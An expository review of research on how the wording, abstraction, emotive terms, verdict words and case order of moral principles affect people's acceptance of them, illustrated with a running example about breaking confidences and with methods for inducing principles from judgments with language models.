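# How the wording of a moral principle affects whether people accept it

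## How a principle is drawn from a person's judgments and put to them

A moral principle is a general statement about which acts are right and which are wrong. Whether people accept one depends on what it requires, and can also depend on its wording, including how much detail it gives, how warm or harsh its terms are, and whose view it is presented as. Philosophers, psychologists and survey researchers have studied these effects for decades. They now matter in practice because a language model can read a person's verdicts on particular cases, write a general principle that fits them, and ask the person whether she agrees. Developers want such principles partly so that the values guiding an AI system are written in plain words that anyone can inspect.

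A case judgment is a person's verdict on one particular situation, such as "the nurse acted wrongly". An induced principle is a general moral statement that a person or, more usually here, a language model writes to fit a set of case judgments. Acceptance is the person's stated agreement with a principle, which researchers collect as a rating, a yes or no, or a choice between alternatives. The presenter is the model, researcher or company that puts the principle to the person. Very few experiments take a principle induced from one person's judgments, vary its wording and measure that same person's acceptance, so most of the evidence comes from related settings.

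Moral philosophy has an older version of this exchange, which John Rawls called reflective equilibrium. A person revises her principles to fit her firmest judgments about cases, and revises judgments that clash with a principle she finds compelling, until the two agree. Brophy (2025) stresses in *Wide Reflective Equilibrium in LLM Alignment* that neither principles nor judgments have priority. Critics object that the process can end in several different sets of beliefs, each coherent.

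### Five judgments about breaking a confidence

Suppose a person considers five cases in which someone breaks a confidence. She thinks it is wrong when a nurse tells a patient's family about a diagnosis the patient wanted kept private, when a colleague tells the boss that a co-worker is job-hunting, and when a friend repeats a secret to amuse others. She thinks it is right when a teacher reports abuse that a pupil confided, and when a doctor warns a patient's brother of a lethal but treatable inherited condition.

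A model might write a harm principle, under which breaking a confidence is right when it prevents serious harm and otherwise wrong. This matches her verdicts in all five cases. So does a protection principle, under which breaking a confidence is right when it protects someone who cannot protect himself and otherwise wrong. The pupil is a child in an adult's power, and the brother cannot guard against a disease he has never heard of. In the other three cases, silence would not have seriously harmed anyone, and nobody needed protecting.

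The two principles lead to different judgments about a sixth case. A man confides to a friend that he is draining his business partner's savings. The partner knows and could stop it by calling the bank, but does nothing for his own reasons. The friend reports the fraud.

| Who breaks the confidence | Her verdict | Harm principle | Protection principle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nurse tells the family | wrong | wrong | wrong |
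| Colleague tells the boss | wrong | wrong | wrong |
| Friend amuses others | wrong | wrong | wrong |
| Teacher reports abuse | right | right | right |
| Doctor warns the brother | right | right | right |
| Friend reports the fraud | not asked | right | wrong |

A better model would not help, because the five judgments do not contain the missing information. If every verdict is either "right" or "wrong", then *k* cases that she has not judged allow 2^*k* patterns of verdict (1,024 for ten cases), all compatible with what she has said. Most of those patterns match no rule that anyone would bother to state, and a preference for simple rules rules out many others, but it hardly helps to choose between the harm and protection principles. Asking her about the fraud would distinguish these two, but not every other pair. For example, the principle that breaking a confidence is right only to protect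 life or health also fits all five judgments, and it agrees with the protection principle about the fraud. If she has never thought about a case like the fraud, whether she accepts one principle or the other may depend on how it sounds.

### Inverse Constitutional AI

The systems that write principles have mostly worked on choices between chatbot answers and not on moral cases, though the logic carries over. Their background is constitutional AI, a training method in which developers give a language model a written list of principles, the constitution, and the model criticises and ranks answers by it. Findeis, Hüllermeier and colleagues (2024), in *Inverse Constitutional AI*, run this backwards. They start from pairs of answers, each with a record of which answer an annotator preferred, and look for the constitution *c*, of at most *n* principles, that maximises

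agreement(*p*ₒ, *p*_M(*c*)).

Here *p*ₒ is the original preferences and *p*_M(*c*) is the preferences that a model M produces when it follows *c*. Agreement is the percentage of pairs on which the two match. The search therefore selects principles by how a model responds to them. It has five steps.

1. Generation. A language model receives one pair at a time, along with the annotator's choice, and proposes rules that might explain it. The model chooses the words here, within limits that the researchers set: every rule opens with "Select the response that" and runs to ten words or fewer. By default the researchers use two prompts, one of which steers the model towards rules about bad traits.
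2. Clustering. An embedding model turns each rule into a string of numbers, so that rules with similar meanings lie close together, and a standard algorithm sorts them into groups. The wording stays as it was.
3. Subsampling. The program draws one rule at random from each group and drops the rest. Chance, then, settles which of several near-identical wordings survives.
4. Testing. A model reads each surviving rule against each pair and reports which answer the rule favours, or that the rule does not apply. It writes no principle at this step, but the result depends on how it takes the words.
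5. Filtering. The program discards rules that do not improve the reconstruction, along with rules that apply to fewer than 10 per cent of pairs (the default). It ranks the others by correct minus incorrect predictions and keeps the top *n*.

Small settings in the first step, such as a word limit, can considerably affect the resulting principle. If the ten-word limit were applied to the confidence cases, "Breaking a confidence is right when it prevents serious harm" would just fit. The protection principle is thirteen words long even without "otherwise wrong", so it would have to be shortened to something like "protects the helpless", which is more moving and may be a different rule.

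The testing step matters because a plausible explanation of one choice may not predict any others. Findeis and colleagues generated thirty artificial choices from three known rules (cats over dogs, green over blue, lemon ice cream over raspberry). A model following the induced constitution matched 87 per cent of the choices. When the researchers skipped testing and filtering and kept rules at random, the match fell to 52 per cent, close to chance.

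They also wrote constitutions for two individual users, one with twelve recorded choices and one with nine. A model using each user's own three-principle constitution matched 93 per cent of the first user's choices and 94 per cent of the second's, compared with 83 and 89 per cent for a model with no constitution. Averaged over six runs, this is a gain of about one choice for the first user and half a choice for the second, and the researchers tested the rules on the same choices that had produced them. The result suggests only that personal constitutions may be possible. For these users, the researchers also changed the prompt to demand rules of the form "select x over y if z" and forbid generic ones, so the prompt partly determined how abstract each person's principles were.

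Larger studies of individuals also measure success by prediction. In *Value Profiles for Encoding Human Variation*, Sorensen, Mishra and colleagues (2025) had a language model condense a rater's past answers, on matters such as political opinion and hate speech, into a short description of that rater's values. On four large datasets, the descriptions kept over 70 per cent of the information that a second model could extract from the answers themselves. But a description that predicts a rater's answers well may still be one she would reject, or would accept only if it were reworded.

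Findeis and colleagues acknowledge that several different constitutions may reconstruct the same data equally well, and that a good fit does not show that the annotator used any of them. They add that someone with bad intentions could pick whichever explanation suited them.

### Grounded Constitutional AI

*Beyond Preferences* (Bell, Neubauer da Costa Schertel and colleagues, 2026) illustrates how wide the gap can be with an example from a public dataset of chatbot answers. A user writes, "I have a flurk in my glooben!" In one answer, the chatbot apologises for not speaking the language and asks the user to repeat the question in English. In a longer answer, it repeats the two odd words and asks the user to explain them. The annotator preferred the longer answer. From this choice alone, a model could reasonably infer that the annotator likes complete and detailed answers.

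But the annotator also wrote down reasons, which were about tone. The short answer came across as a little snarky, and its request for English seemed dismissive, while the longer one was considerate and open to a playful user. "Prefer detail" and "do not be dismissive" both fit the choice, just as harm and protection both fit the five confidences, but they would favor different answers if the choice were between a curt answer and a long, condescending one.

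In response, Bell and colleagues built Grounded Constitutional AI, which uses such reasons alongside the choices. It also uses survey respondents' free-text statements about what principles AI should follow in general. The system processes both kinds of text in four steps.

A model first rephrases each text as one or more principles. It chooses the wording, under instructions to make the principles generally applicable and leave out the specific things the respondent discussed. One respondent wrote, "Do not show me any vile or unethical responses", which the model rephrased as "AI should not provide vile or unethical responses". This turned a request about what one person wanted to see into a rule for everybody. The same respondent's closing sentence, "Always be respectful", has no counterpart in the list of principles that Bell and colleagues print.

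The system then clusters principles with similar meanings, without changing them. For the general statements, it uses a method designed to keep a minority's values from being lost in larger groups.

A model then condenses the five principles nearest the centre of each cluster into one, instructed to capture the general idea and not list every detail. This is the second time a model has written the wording, so the summary is a new sentence two steps removed from anything a person wrote. Inverse Constitutional AI would have kept one of the existing sentences at this step.

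In the last step, the system scores the principles. For those drawn from annotators' reasons, a model uses each one to predict the recorded choices, and the score is the number of correct predictions divided by the number of relevant choices plus nine. The added nine penalises narrow principles: one that correctly predicts all nine of its relevant choices scores 0.5, while one that correctly predicts 90 out of 100 scores 0.83. The general statements have no recorded choices to test them against, so the system scores each cluster of them by how close together its members are, as a rough proxy for consensus. The model writes nothing at this stage, but the formula favours broad principles, which are often worded abstractly.

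Reasons would also help with the confidences, up to a point. If the person said of the pupil, "she had nobody else to turn to", protection would look like the better guess; if she said of the brother, "he would have died", harm would. She might well say both. Bell and colleagues accept that reasons can rule out some principles and still leave more than one, and they regard the remaining uncertainty as inherent in inferring principles from annotations. They also warn against treating their scores as evidence that people support the principles, since the people behind the data have never seen them.

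### Putting the principle to the person

None of these systems shows the finished principle to the person whose judgments went into it, although Bell and colleagues asked a separate group of participants whether they agreed with theirs. *From Weights to Words* (Wojtowicz, Nayak and Andreas, 2026) comes closer to doing so. Its 450 participants each chose the "more ethical or understandable" action in twenty everyday moral dilemmas. A language model had already drawn up ten dimensions on which such actions differ, including privacy, social harmony and moral integrity, and written their names and descriptions. After every choice, one group of participants saw three statements of what the system inferred from it and could affirm or remove each one. Another group could correct the inferences on a five-level scale.

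With these responses, the system predicted a participant's other choices more accurately than a model that had only the choices, by 4.5 percentage points in the first group and 2.3 in the second. In a parallel study, 449 people chose between films. Affirming and removing inferences did not improve accuracy there (the change was −0.7 points), yet participants preferred the summaries of their taste that drew on this feedback and rated the resulting predictions as more accurate. The comparison is a little uneven, because the researchers re-tuned the model before computing accuracy, while participants had judged the output of the original settings. Even so, the result gives some reason to doubt that a person's approval of a description shows that it is right.

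Wojtowicz and colleagues tested statements about preferences, not full principles, and worded each inference only one way. Participants could reject the model's inference, but had no way to say that they would have agreed if the model had used a different name for the dimension.

The model in the confidence example has the same freedom. Even after it has settled on the harm principle, it must still compose a sentence and present it. Four features of the wording may affect the person's answer, regardless of who should choose them. One is the abstraction level, meaning how much detail about agents, acts and circumstances the wording leaves out. "Preventing harm can outweigh privacy" leaves out nearly all of it, while a sentence about doctors, brothers and inherited disease keeps most. Another is emotive meaning, the approval or disapproval that a word conveys beyond what it describes, as when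 "breaking" a confidence becomes "betraying" one. The model may also attribute the principle to the person, opening with "You believe that...". Or it may add a source cue, which is information about who states or backs the principle, such as "ethicists agree" or "written by an AI".

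## When two wordings state the same principle

To test whether wording alone changes a person's answer, a researcher has to keep the principle the same. Two wordings are equivalent if they give the same verdict in every possible case. A framing effect is a difference in response caused by a difference between equivalent wordings. If two statements give different verdicts in some case, a person who accepts one and rejects the other may be reacting to what they require.

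"Breaking a confidence is wrong unless it prevents serious harm" and "Breaking a confidence is right only when it prevents serious harm" are equivalent if every act is either right or wrong. The first wording implies that a disclosure that prevents no serious harm is wrong. The second implies only that it is not right, so someone who thinks a few such disclosures are excusable, though neither right nor wrong, could accept the second wording and reject the first.

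Read strictly, neither wording settles whether disclosing a confidence is right when it does prevent serious harm, though most listeners would probably take both to imply that it is. This is why showing that two wordings are equivalent requires an argument about what the words mean. Checking cases is not enough, because different principles can imply the same judgment in every case checked, as the harm and protection principles did for all five confidences.

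"People's privacy should be respected" is not equivalent to either wording. If it is read strictly, it implies that the teacher and the doctor acted wrongly, which contradicts two of her five judgments. It can also be read loosely, as a reminder that privacy matters, and then it implies nothing about whether they did. It is an emphasis frame, a wording that stresses some considerations over others and so may change the content as well as the expression. She might well agree with it as a reminder but reject it as a rule, and we would learn very little from that about the effect of wording.

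Even standard experiments do not always use equivalent wordings. In the best known, people choose between programmes to fight a disease that would otherwise kill 600. Some read that under one programme "200 people will be saved", others that "400 people will die". If a reader takes the first wording to mean "at least 200", the two are not equivalent, because the first allows for fewer than 400 deaths. Mandel (2022), in *Framing, equivalence, and rational inference*, argues that researchers sometimes assume two wordings are equivalent when they are not, and that their results then support no conclusion about anyone's rationality.

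### What a speaker's choice of words gives away

Two logically equivalent wordings can give a listener different information, because she also learns which one the speaker chose. Sher and McKenzie (2006), in *Information Leakage from Logically Equivalent Frames*, therefore introduced a stricter standard. Two wordings are information equivalent if the listener can infer nothing relevant to her decision from the speaker's choice between them. If she can infer something relevant, the wording leaks information.

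The argument is short. Suppose a speaker can say either 'A' or 'B', which are logically equivalent, and is more likely to say 'A' when some background condition C holds:

P('A' | C) > P('A' | not C).

By Bayes' rule, hearing 'A' multiplies the odds of C by the ratio of these two probabilities, which is greater than one. Hearing 'B' multiplies the odds by the matching ratio for 'B', which is less than one. It follows that

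P(C | 'A') > P(C | 'B').

Sher and McKenzie (2008) point out in *Framing Effects and Rationality* that two logically equivalent wordings have the same implications, but which one a speaker chose is a separate fact, and it can give the listener information. If that information matters to the decision, a rational listener should respond differently to the two wordings.

They tested whether speakers do this by having people roll a die six times and describe the result. For some participants, five sides of the die were black and one was white, and for others the colours were reversed. When each colour came up three times, 83 per cent of participants described the result by the number of blacks if black was the rare colour on their die, compared with 36 per cent if it was the common one. A listener who initially thought both dice equally likely should therefore put the chance that black was the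 rare colour at about 70 per cent if she heard the number of blacks, and about 21 per cent if she heard the number of whites.

Listeners also pick up such hints without trying. In one experiment, people were given one full and one empty glass. They were more likely to hand over the glass that had started full when asked for "a half-empty cup" than when asked for "a half-full cup", though few knew what the task was about. In another experiment, participants described a research team with a fixed rate of success. They were much more likely to report its successes instead of its failures if they had read that the team was brilliant than if they had read that it was hopeless. A patient who prefers a treatment that a doctor describes as having "80 per cent survival" to one described as having "20 per cent mortality" may thus be responding sensibly to an implicit recommendation.

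One could object that this information is part of what the sentence means, in which case the wordings were never equivalent. Fisher (2020) discusses this question in *Meaning and framing*. We can avoid settling it by counting two wordings as equivalent when they give the same verdict in every case, as "half full" and "half empty" do because they are true of exactly the same glasses.

A more serious objection is that the account shows only how wording *could* influence a rational listener, and people may be influenced for other reasons. Leong (2017) describes two rival explanations, neither of which depends on the quality of the beef. One is that "lean" calls up more pleasant associations than "fat". The other is that people who read "lean" recall favourable evidence first, and end up recalling more of it.

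The best evidence against this objection comes from sentences about groups. *How syntax promotes stereotypes* (Holmes, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports two preregistered experiments with 1,593 people. In the first, participants read a report that girls do just as well as boys at maths, or that boys do just as well as girls. The two statements are logically equivalent, but in each the group named second sounds like the standard. Participants then said which sex was naturally better at maths, and took a separate test of how well they could infer a journalist's beliefs from his choice of sentence. Those who picked the group named second averaged 80 per cent on the test, compared with 70 per cent for those who picked the group named first.

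This is a correlation, and not a large one, but it is hard to explain by associations alone. Holmes and colleagues also conclude that people can detect an implication and decline to accept it. Participants who named the sentences as an influence on their answer were less swayed by the order, but only when the groups carried a stereotype about maths. With groups such as Montanans and Wyomingites, these participants were swayed as much as everyone else.

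It is less clear how far leakage explains other framing effects. Sher and McKenzie say they do not know how far it explains the effect in the disease problem. They gave participants a full description of both programmes and asked them to describe each for a committee. The certain option was described by the number of lives saved by 81 per cent of those who preferred it and 48 per cent of those who preferred the gamble. However, nearly everyone described the gamble partly in lives and partly in deaths, which is not how the original experiment presents it.

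With moral principles, the information leaked by the wording would usually be about the presenter. Someone who thinks people disclose secrets too freely may be more likely to say that disclosure is "right only when it prevents serious harm", as a correction. A listener would then learn something about the presenter's attitude, and could reasonably give it weight if she trusted the presenter's moral judgment, but she would learn nothing more about which disclosures the principle permits.

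When a language model presents the principle, the choice of wording may not reflect any attitude. The system that Findeis and colleagues built picks one of several near-identical wordings at random, so 'A' is no more likely when C holds than when it does not, and the condition in the argument above fails. Inferring an opinion from the choice of wording is normally sound, but it does not work in this setting. If the model composes the sentence itself, the choice may still reflect something, such as the fact that three of her five verdicts were "wrong", but she already knows this.

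### Bermúdez on rational framing effects

On the leakage account, a framing effect can be reasonable because the listener has learned something. In *Against extensionality*, Bermúdez (2022) defends some framing effects in people who have nothing left to learn. He argues against the extensionality principle, the view that how we describe an outcome should not affect our preferences about it.

His main example is Agamemnon, who can get the wind his fleet needs to reach Troy only by sacrificing his daughter Iphigenia. Agamemnon prefers following the will of the goddess Artemis to failing his ships and people, and he prefers failing them to murdering his daughter. Yet he knows that following Artemis's will and murdering his daughter are the same act. If F₁(*o*) and F₂(*o*) are one outcome under these two descriptions, and A is the alternative, he prefers F₁(*o*) to A and A to F₂(*o*).

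Bermúdez calls such preferences quasi-cyclical. In a true cycle, a person prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, so she prefers another option to whichever one she picks. Agamemnon has only two options, but he sees one of them in two ways. Bermúdez argues that this can be rational because preferences rest on reasons, and some reasons apply to an act only under a particular description. Someone facing a hard decision ought to be sensitive to all the relevant reasons, so she may have to consider the same act under several descriptions. If her preferences then conflict, the conflict comes from doing what rationality requires. In the usual laboratory case, by contrast, people typically fail to notice that the options are the same and revise their preferences once told.

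The woman with the five confidences could be in a similar position over the fraud. She might prefer stopping a theft to staying silent, and staying silent to betraying a friend, while knowing that reporting the fraud would both stop a theft and betray a friend.

However, Fisher (2022), in *Defining preferences over framed outcomes does not secure agents' rationality*, argues that people cannot confine their preferences to an outcome as described once they know that another description also fits it. Dohrn (2024), in *Can quasi-cyclical preferences be rational?*, grants that emotions, desires and reasons can depend on the description, but doubts that preferences do. A preference should help to explain what a person deliberately does, and she must either report the fraud or keep quiet. If she regrets her choice afterwards, that may show only that she had conflicting desires or has changed her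 mind.

Bermúdez answers, in a passage Dohrn quotes, that some reasons lose their force when a person steps back from the description that gave rise to them. Dohrn finds it unclear whether this means that the reasons merely stop motivating her, or that she would be wrong to ignore them. Even if Bermúdez's claim is true, he argues, it does not follow that preferences themselves depend on descriptions.

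The critics seem to have the stronger case about choices between actions. Their objection has less force against acceptance, since agreeing with a principle on a scale from one to seven doesn't commit anyone to an act and can express one side of a conflict. But Bermúdez's examples only partly carry over to principles. "Murdering his daughter" and "following Artemis's will" describe the same act at Aulis but very different acts elsewhere, so principles built on the two phrases would not be equivalent. His argument therefore mostly supports being moved by emphasis frames, and does little to defend someone who accepts "wrong unless it prevents serious harm" and rejects "right only when it prevents serious harm".

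In *Incomplete Preferences and Rational Framing Effects*, a reply to Bermúdez, Sher and McKenzie offer a more modest defence of some framing effects. They observe that the case against framing effects assumes complete preferences, meaning that for any two options, a person must either prefer one or value them exactly equally. Real preferences have gaps. Someone may value a mug at somewhere between five and ten dollars, with no exact price at which she would be indifferent. Or, like a young man Sartre described, she may be torn between a parent and a cause, with no higher principle to settle the matter. If neither option is better by her own values, she can choose differently under different descriptions without making a mistake. They add that subtler problems arise when she chooses repeatedly.

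The choice between the harm and protection principles may well be of this kind, because her five judgments do not decide it. If she has no settled view about cases like the fraud, she can let the wording tip her towards either principle without making an error. But the model or its developer would be wrong to treat her answer as a report of what she already believed. Letting the wording tip her could be an error if she has a settled view, or if she has already accepted one of two equivalent wordings and understands that they are equivalent. If she then rejects the other, she contradicts herself, unless the choice of words gave her relevant information.

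### Wordings that a model applies

When a principle that people accept is used to guide an AI system, it is often reworded. *C3AI* (Kyrychenko, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) gives an example of the usual conversion. The statement for people is "The assistant should not disclose any personal information", and the matching instruction for a model is "Choose the response that does not disclose any personal information". These differ when both available responses disclose personal information, although most people would take them as the same rule. Both responses violate the statement, but the instruction gives no guidance on which to choose.

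Their study also offers evidence on whether a model follows some wordings better than others. They collected 185 principles from earlier AI research, public consultation and psychology, and put each in the form "Choose the response that...". A small language model, Llama-3-8B, then applied every principle to the same 1,800 conversations, choosing between two responses in each. On average, its choice matched a person's 57.8 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing.

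Two of the researchers labelled each principle as positive (what a response should be or do) or negative (what it should avoid), and as about traits or behaviour. In a regression, the odds ratio was 1.27 for positive over negative wording (95 per cent confidence interval 1.22 to 1.32) and 0.95 for trait over behaviour wording (0.91 to 0.98).

The first result is a 27 per cent increase in the odds of a match, though Kyrychenko and colleagues describe it as making a match 27 per cent more likely. The odds are the chance of a match divided by the chance of no match. If negative principles matched 55 per cent of the time, the odds would be 55 to 45, or 1.22. Multiplying by 1.27 gives 1.55, which corresponds to a match rate of about 61 per cent, a gain of six percentage points. By the same arithmetic, an odds ratio of 0.95 would lower a match rate of 57.8 per cent by little more than one point.

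The regression also cannot separate wording from content. The researchers illustrate the difference between positive and negative wording with "most reliable" and "least unreliable", which ought to pick the same response every time, but the principles in the regression differed in subject as well as wording. One principle they labelled negative urges caution about medical advice, and it matched human choices only 51.3 per cent of the time. Most conversations have nothing to do with medicine, so it would probably have done just as badly in a positive form. A direct test would give the model both wordings of each principle on the same conversations and count how often its choices differed.

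The study also did not measure acceptance. Its data came from people who chose between responses, and nobody asked them whether they agreed with the principles.

The pattern changed again when Kyrychenko and colleagues trained models on principles from the constitution published by Anthropic, which developed constitutional AI. They used a separate copy of Llama-3-8B to compare the trained models' responses with the original model's, using each principle as the standard. The trained models mostly did best on negative principles, such as avoiding aggression, and poorly on positive and abstract ones, such as respect for human rights. However, the lowest score was on a negatively worded principle about ethical sensitivity. The principles in these comparisons, too, differed in content as well as wording, but the results suggest that the best wording for choosing between responses may not be the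 best for training a model to write them.

In *Values Shape What Self-Improving Coding Agents Build*, Liang, Waldner and Miikkulainen (2026) came closer to testing rewording, because they rewrote the same statements. Their agents, built on a Claude model, spent up to fifteen sessions improving a program, guided by a short statement of values. One statement favoured openness to change, and another favoured conservation, meaning proven methods. The researchers rewrote each as rules, as outcomes to weigh, and as traits of character, trying to keep its commitments the same. They ran every version ten times on one programming contest problem. The mean final scores were as follows.

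| Form of the statement | Openness | Conservation |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 571,927 | 511,544 |
| Rules | 559,659 | 478,644 |
| Outcomes | 561,063 | 524,396 |
| Traits of character | 566,676 | 519,751 |

Only two of the six rewrites differed significantly from their originals. Openness written as rules and openness written as outcomes each scored about 2 per cent lower. With six comparisons, p-values of 0.024 and 0.023 are fairly weak evidence. Every version of openness still scored higher than every version of conservation, so no rewrite closed the gap between the two values.

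The rewrites were also longer, at about 170 words compared with 135, and Liang and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot attribute the changes to the form alone. Length may not be the main problem, because irrelevant text about as long as the original statements made no detectable difference to scores on the same contest problem, although it lowered them on another task. The rules version also changed the content. It replaced an instruction to "prefer" a bold transformation over a safe tweak with one that the agent "MUST" take a bold transformation. A preference allows exceptions that a command rules out, so the two wordings were not equivalent.

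## How far rewording moves moral judgments

The most studied kind of rewording in experiments with people is valence framing, which describes an option either by the good it does or by the harm it leaves, as the two versions of the disease problem do. McDonald, Graves and colleagues (2021), in *Valence framing effects on moral judgments*, pooled 146 experiments on it from 109 articles, with 49,564 participants. They included only experiments whose positive and negative wordings had the same expected value.

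To compare experiments that asked different questions, they converted each result to Cohen's *d*, the difference between two groups' average answers divided by the standard deviation of the answers. The average *d* was 0.50 (95 per cent confidence interval 0.44 to 0.57) across experiments that gave each wording to a separate group. If half of people accept an option under one wording, a shift of that size would raise acceptance under the other to about 69 per cent, assuming that people's leanings follow a bell curve.

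This average is probably too high. Small experiments reported larger effects than big ones, and results clustered at the conventional threshold for significance, which suggests that weaker findings went unpublished. When McDonald and colleagues added 93 hypothetical results to compensate for the missing ones, the average fell to 0.22 (0.16 to 0.28). An effect of that size would raise acceptance from 50 to about 59 per cent. The correction is rough, because it assumes that missing studies explain the whole difference between small and large experiments.

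The effects also varied a great deal. McDonald and colleagues estimated the variance of the true effects at 0.10, which implies that, before any correction, most of them lie between about −0.1 and 1.1. The rewording therefore probably has no effect in some settings.

Most of this evidence comes from one story, the disease problem. Of 243 results, 116 used its original form and another 91 used a modified version. In the original experiment, 72 per cent of people favoured the certain programme when they read how many it would save, and 22 per cent when they read how many would die. But favouring a programme is not the same as accepting a general principle. Demaree-Cotton (2016), in *Do Framing Effects Make Moral Intuitions Unreliable?*, excludes the original experiment from her review because it asked people to choose rather than to judge what was right. The effect was not significantly smaller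 in stories where no lives were at stake, as might be the case in a story about keeping a confidence, but only 25 results came from such stories.

### Wrong, forbidden, blameworthy

Any moral principle needs a word for its verdict. A model could write that breaking a confidence is "wrong", "forbidden" or "blameworthy" unless it prevents serious harm. *Wording effects in moral judgments* (O'Hara, Sinnott-Armstrong and Sinnott-Armstrong, 2010) tested how much this choice matters. Its 740 participants read fifteen short stories about such things as runaway trains, lost wallets and incest, and rated their agreement with statements like "turning the train was wrong" from one to nine. Each participant saw only one of four adjectives, and half saw it preceded by "morally".

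Condemnation averaged 5.81 for "wrong", 5.80 for "inappropriate", 5.59 for "forbidden" and 5.45 for "blameworthy", a range of about a third of a point. Adding "morally" lowered the average from 5.76 to 5.57. Most of that drop came from two stories about disgusting ways of eating, where the average fell from 4.09 to 3.37. The researchers found no effect of wording in stories about deceit, or about harm and offence, which are probably the closest to breaking a confidence.

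The four words differ in meaning. A person who could not have known better may do something wrong without being blameworthy, so some of the gap may reflect that difference, and the gap is still small. By comparison, people condemned the three train stories more when the mildest came last (4.90) than when it came first (3.73). The adjective by itself made a difference in two groups of stories, about victimless offences and disgusting acts, but it did not move either group's average across the midpoint of the scale. O'Hara and colleagues infer that wording affects how strongly people condemn an act more than whether they condemn it. Averages for single stories sometimes crossed the midpoint, though. In one condition, agreement that it was wrong to push a man in front of a train to save others averaged 5.53, while agreement that it was blameworthy averaged 3.98.

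Barbosa and Jiménez-Leal (2017), in *It's not right but it's permitted*, asked each of 660 people to judge an act using all the moral terms under study. Participants read three versions of a dilemma in which someone commits a fairly small wrong to prevent a greater harm. The act was legal in one version and carried a four-year jail sentence in another, while the third did not mention the law. People judged the act more harshly when asked whether the agent "should" do it, or whether it was the best action, than when asked whether it was wrong, blameworthy, impermissible or unacceptable.

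Barbosa and Jiménez-Leal suggest that people wanted to avoid seeming callous. A simpler explanation is that an act can be permissible without being the one the agent ought to choose, so a participant could consistently deny both that the act was impermissible and that the agent should do it.

The law affected judgments made with every verdict word, but its effect was almost twice as large for "impermissible" as for any other. This could matter for the five confidences, because a nurse who reveals a diagnosis may well be breaking the law, while a friend who gossips is not. A principle about what is "impermissible" might therefore separate these two cases more sharply than one about what is "wrong". The finding is tentative, because when the researchers analysed the results by dilemma instead of by participant, neither the verdict word nor its interaction with the law significantly improved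 the model.

### Forbidding and not allowing

The verbs "forbid" and "allow" seem to make more difference. *Wording Effects in Survey Research Using Meta-Analysis to Explain the Forbid/Allow Asymmetry* (Holleman, 1999) pooled the experiments on them since 1940. People are more likely to answer "no" when asked whether something should be forbidden than "yes" when asked whether it should be allowed, although the two answers appear to express the same opinion. The average effect was quite large but varied greatly between questions.

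One explanation is that people with no strong view say "no" whether they are asked if something should be forbidden or if it should be allowed. Hippler and Schwarz (1986) support this explanation in *Not forbidding isn't allowing* with four experiments on 1,008 German adults. Suppose that 40 per cent of people want something allowed, 30 per cent want it forbidden and 30 per cent are indifferent. Then 70 per cent would say no when asked whether it should be forbidden, but only 40 per cent would say yes when asked whether it should be allowed. The answers would differ by 30 points even though people's views were the same.

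Holleman (1999), in *The Nature of the Forbid/Allow Asymmetry*, reaches a related conclusion from two experiments, one on environmental issues and one on ethnic groups. She argues that questions with "forbid" and "allow" measure the same attitude, but that people express it differently on the answer scale. On either account, the verb changes people's answers but not their moral views. If the woman with the five confidences says that harmless gossip should not be forbidden, a model would be wrong to record that she thinks it should be allowed.

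### The order of cases and the doctrine of double effect

In *Expertise in Moral Reasoning?*, Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2012) asked philosophers, academics in other fields and non-academics to judge pairs of cases, then asked whether they endorsed general principles that bear on those cases. This is the closest research to asking people whether they accept an induced principle, but it did not vary how the principles were worded.

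One pair of cases came from the trolley problem. In Switch, a runaway boxcar is about to kill five people, and someone can divert it onto a side track, where it will kill one. In Push, the only way to stop the boxcar is to push a heavy man in front of it. Many people accept diverting the boxcar and reject pushing the man, although each act kills one person and saves five.

The doctrine of double effect offers a reason for treating the cases differently. It holds that harming someone as a means to a good end is worse than causing the same harm as a foreseen side effect. In Switch, the diversion would save the five even if the side track were empty. In Push, the five can be saved only if the man's body stops the boxcar.

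Half of the participants read Switch first and half read Push first. Those who began with Push were more likely to rate the two acts as equally good or bad, mainly because they judged Switch more harshly after condemning Push. Later, everyone was asked whether using one person's death as a means of saving several is better than, worse than or the same as one death as a side effect of saving several. Answering "worse" counted as endorsing the doctrine.

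In *The Instability of Professional Philosophers' Endorsement of the Famous "Doctrine of the Double Effect"* (2012), a blog post about the study, Schwitzgebel reports that 62 per cent of philosophers who read Switch first endorsed the doctrine, compared with 46 per cent of those who read Push first (p = 0.02). The gap was wider when the order of a second pair of cases, about moral luck, had the same kind of influence. Endorsement was 70 per cent when both orders favoured drawing distinctions and 28 per cent when both discouraged it. Among people with a doctorate and a background in ethics, the figures were 62 and 29 per cent.

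Schwitzgebel interprets this as the order influencing how philosophers judged the cases, with some of them then picking a principle to justify those judgments. All of them had seen every case before they reached the question, so those who started with Push had the same information as the rest.

The study also asked about two other principles: that people who do the same thing with different outcomes by chance deserve different punishments, and that actively killing one person to save several is worse than letting one die to save them. Demaree-Cotton tabulates the share of each group that endorsed each principle under the two orders of the relevant cases. An asterisk marks statistically significant differences.

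| Principle | Philosophers | Other academics | Non-academics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Double effect (Switch-type first / Push-type first) | 62 / 46* | 51 / 55 | 46 / 53* |
| Moral luck (good luck first / bad luck first) | 29 / 45* | 18 / 18 | 20 / 20 |
| Killing and letting die (two mixed orders) | 54 / 58 | 59 / 53 | 52 / 44* |

The results are mixed. Only the philosophers' responses shifted as predicted on double effect. The non-academics' responses shifted slightly the other way, which Schwitzgebel and Cushman say they cannot explain.

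*Philosophers' biased judgments persist despite training, expertise and reflection* (Schwitzgebel and Cushman, 2015), a larger follow-up, did not reproduce the main finding. Its participants were 497 people with graduate degrees in philosophy and 921 with graduate degrees in other subjects. The order again changed how people judged the cases. Participants rated Push and Switch the same 24 per cent of the time when Switch came first, and 45 per cent when it came second. But 59 per cent of philosophers endorsed the doctrine after reading Switch first, compared with 62 per cent after reading it second. The 95 per cent confidence interval for the difference runs from 12 points in the unexpected direction to 6 in the expected one, which rules out a difference close to the original 16 points.

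In the second study, unlike the first, participants worked through disease problems between the trolley cases and the question about the doctrine, and half were told to reflect. Only 66 philosophers who did not know the earlier research took the version most like the original. The results for the two groups being compared were 55 and 54 per cent, but with so few people the study could easily have missed a difference of 16 points.

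A different change of context did have an effect in 2015, when some participants read Drop instead of Push. In Drop, the agent pulls a lever that opens a trapdoor under the man. His death is a means in both cases, so they count the same under the doctrine. But 60 per cent of the non-philosophers endorsed the doctrine after reading Push and 50 per cent after reading Drop. The most likely reason is that they found Push much worse than Switch because it involves laying hands on someone, and the doctrine was a convenient way to justify that judgment. The difference among philosophers was smaller (63 and 57 per cent) and could be chance.

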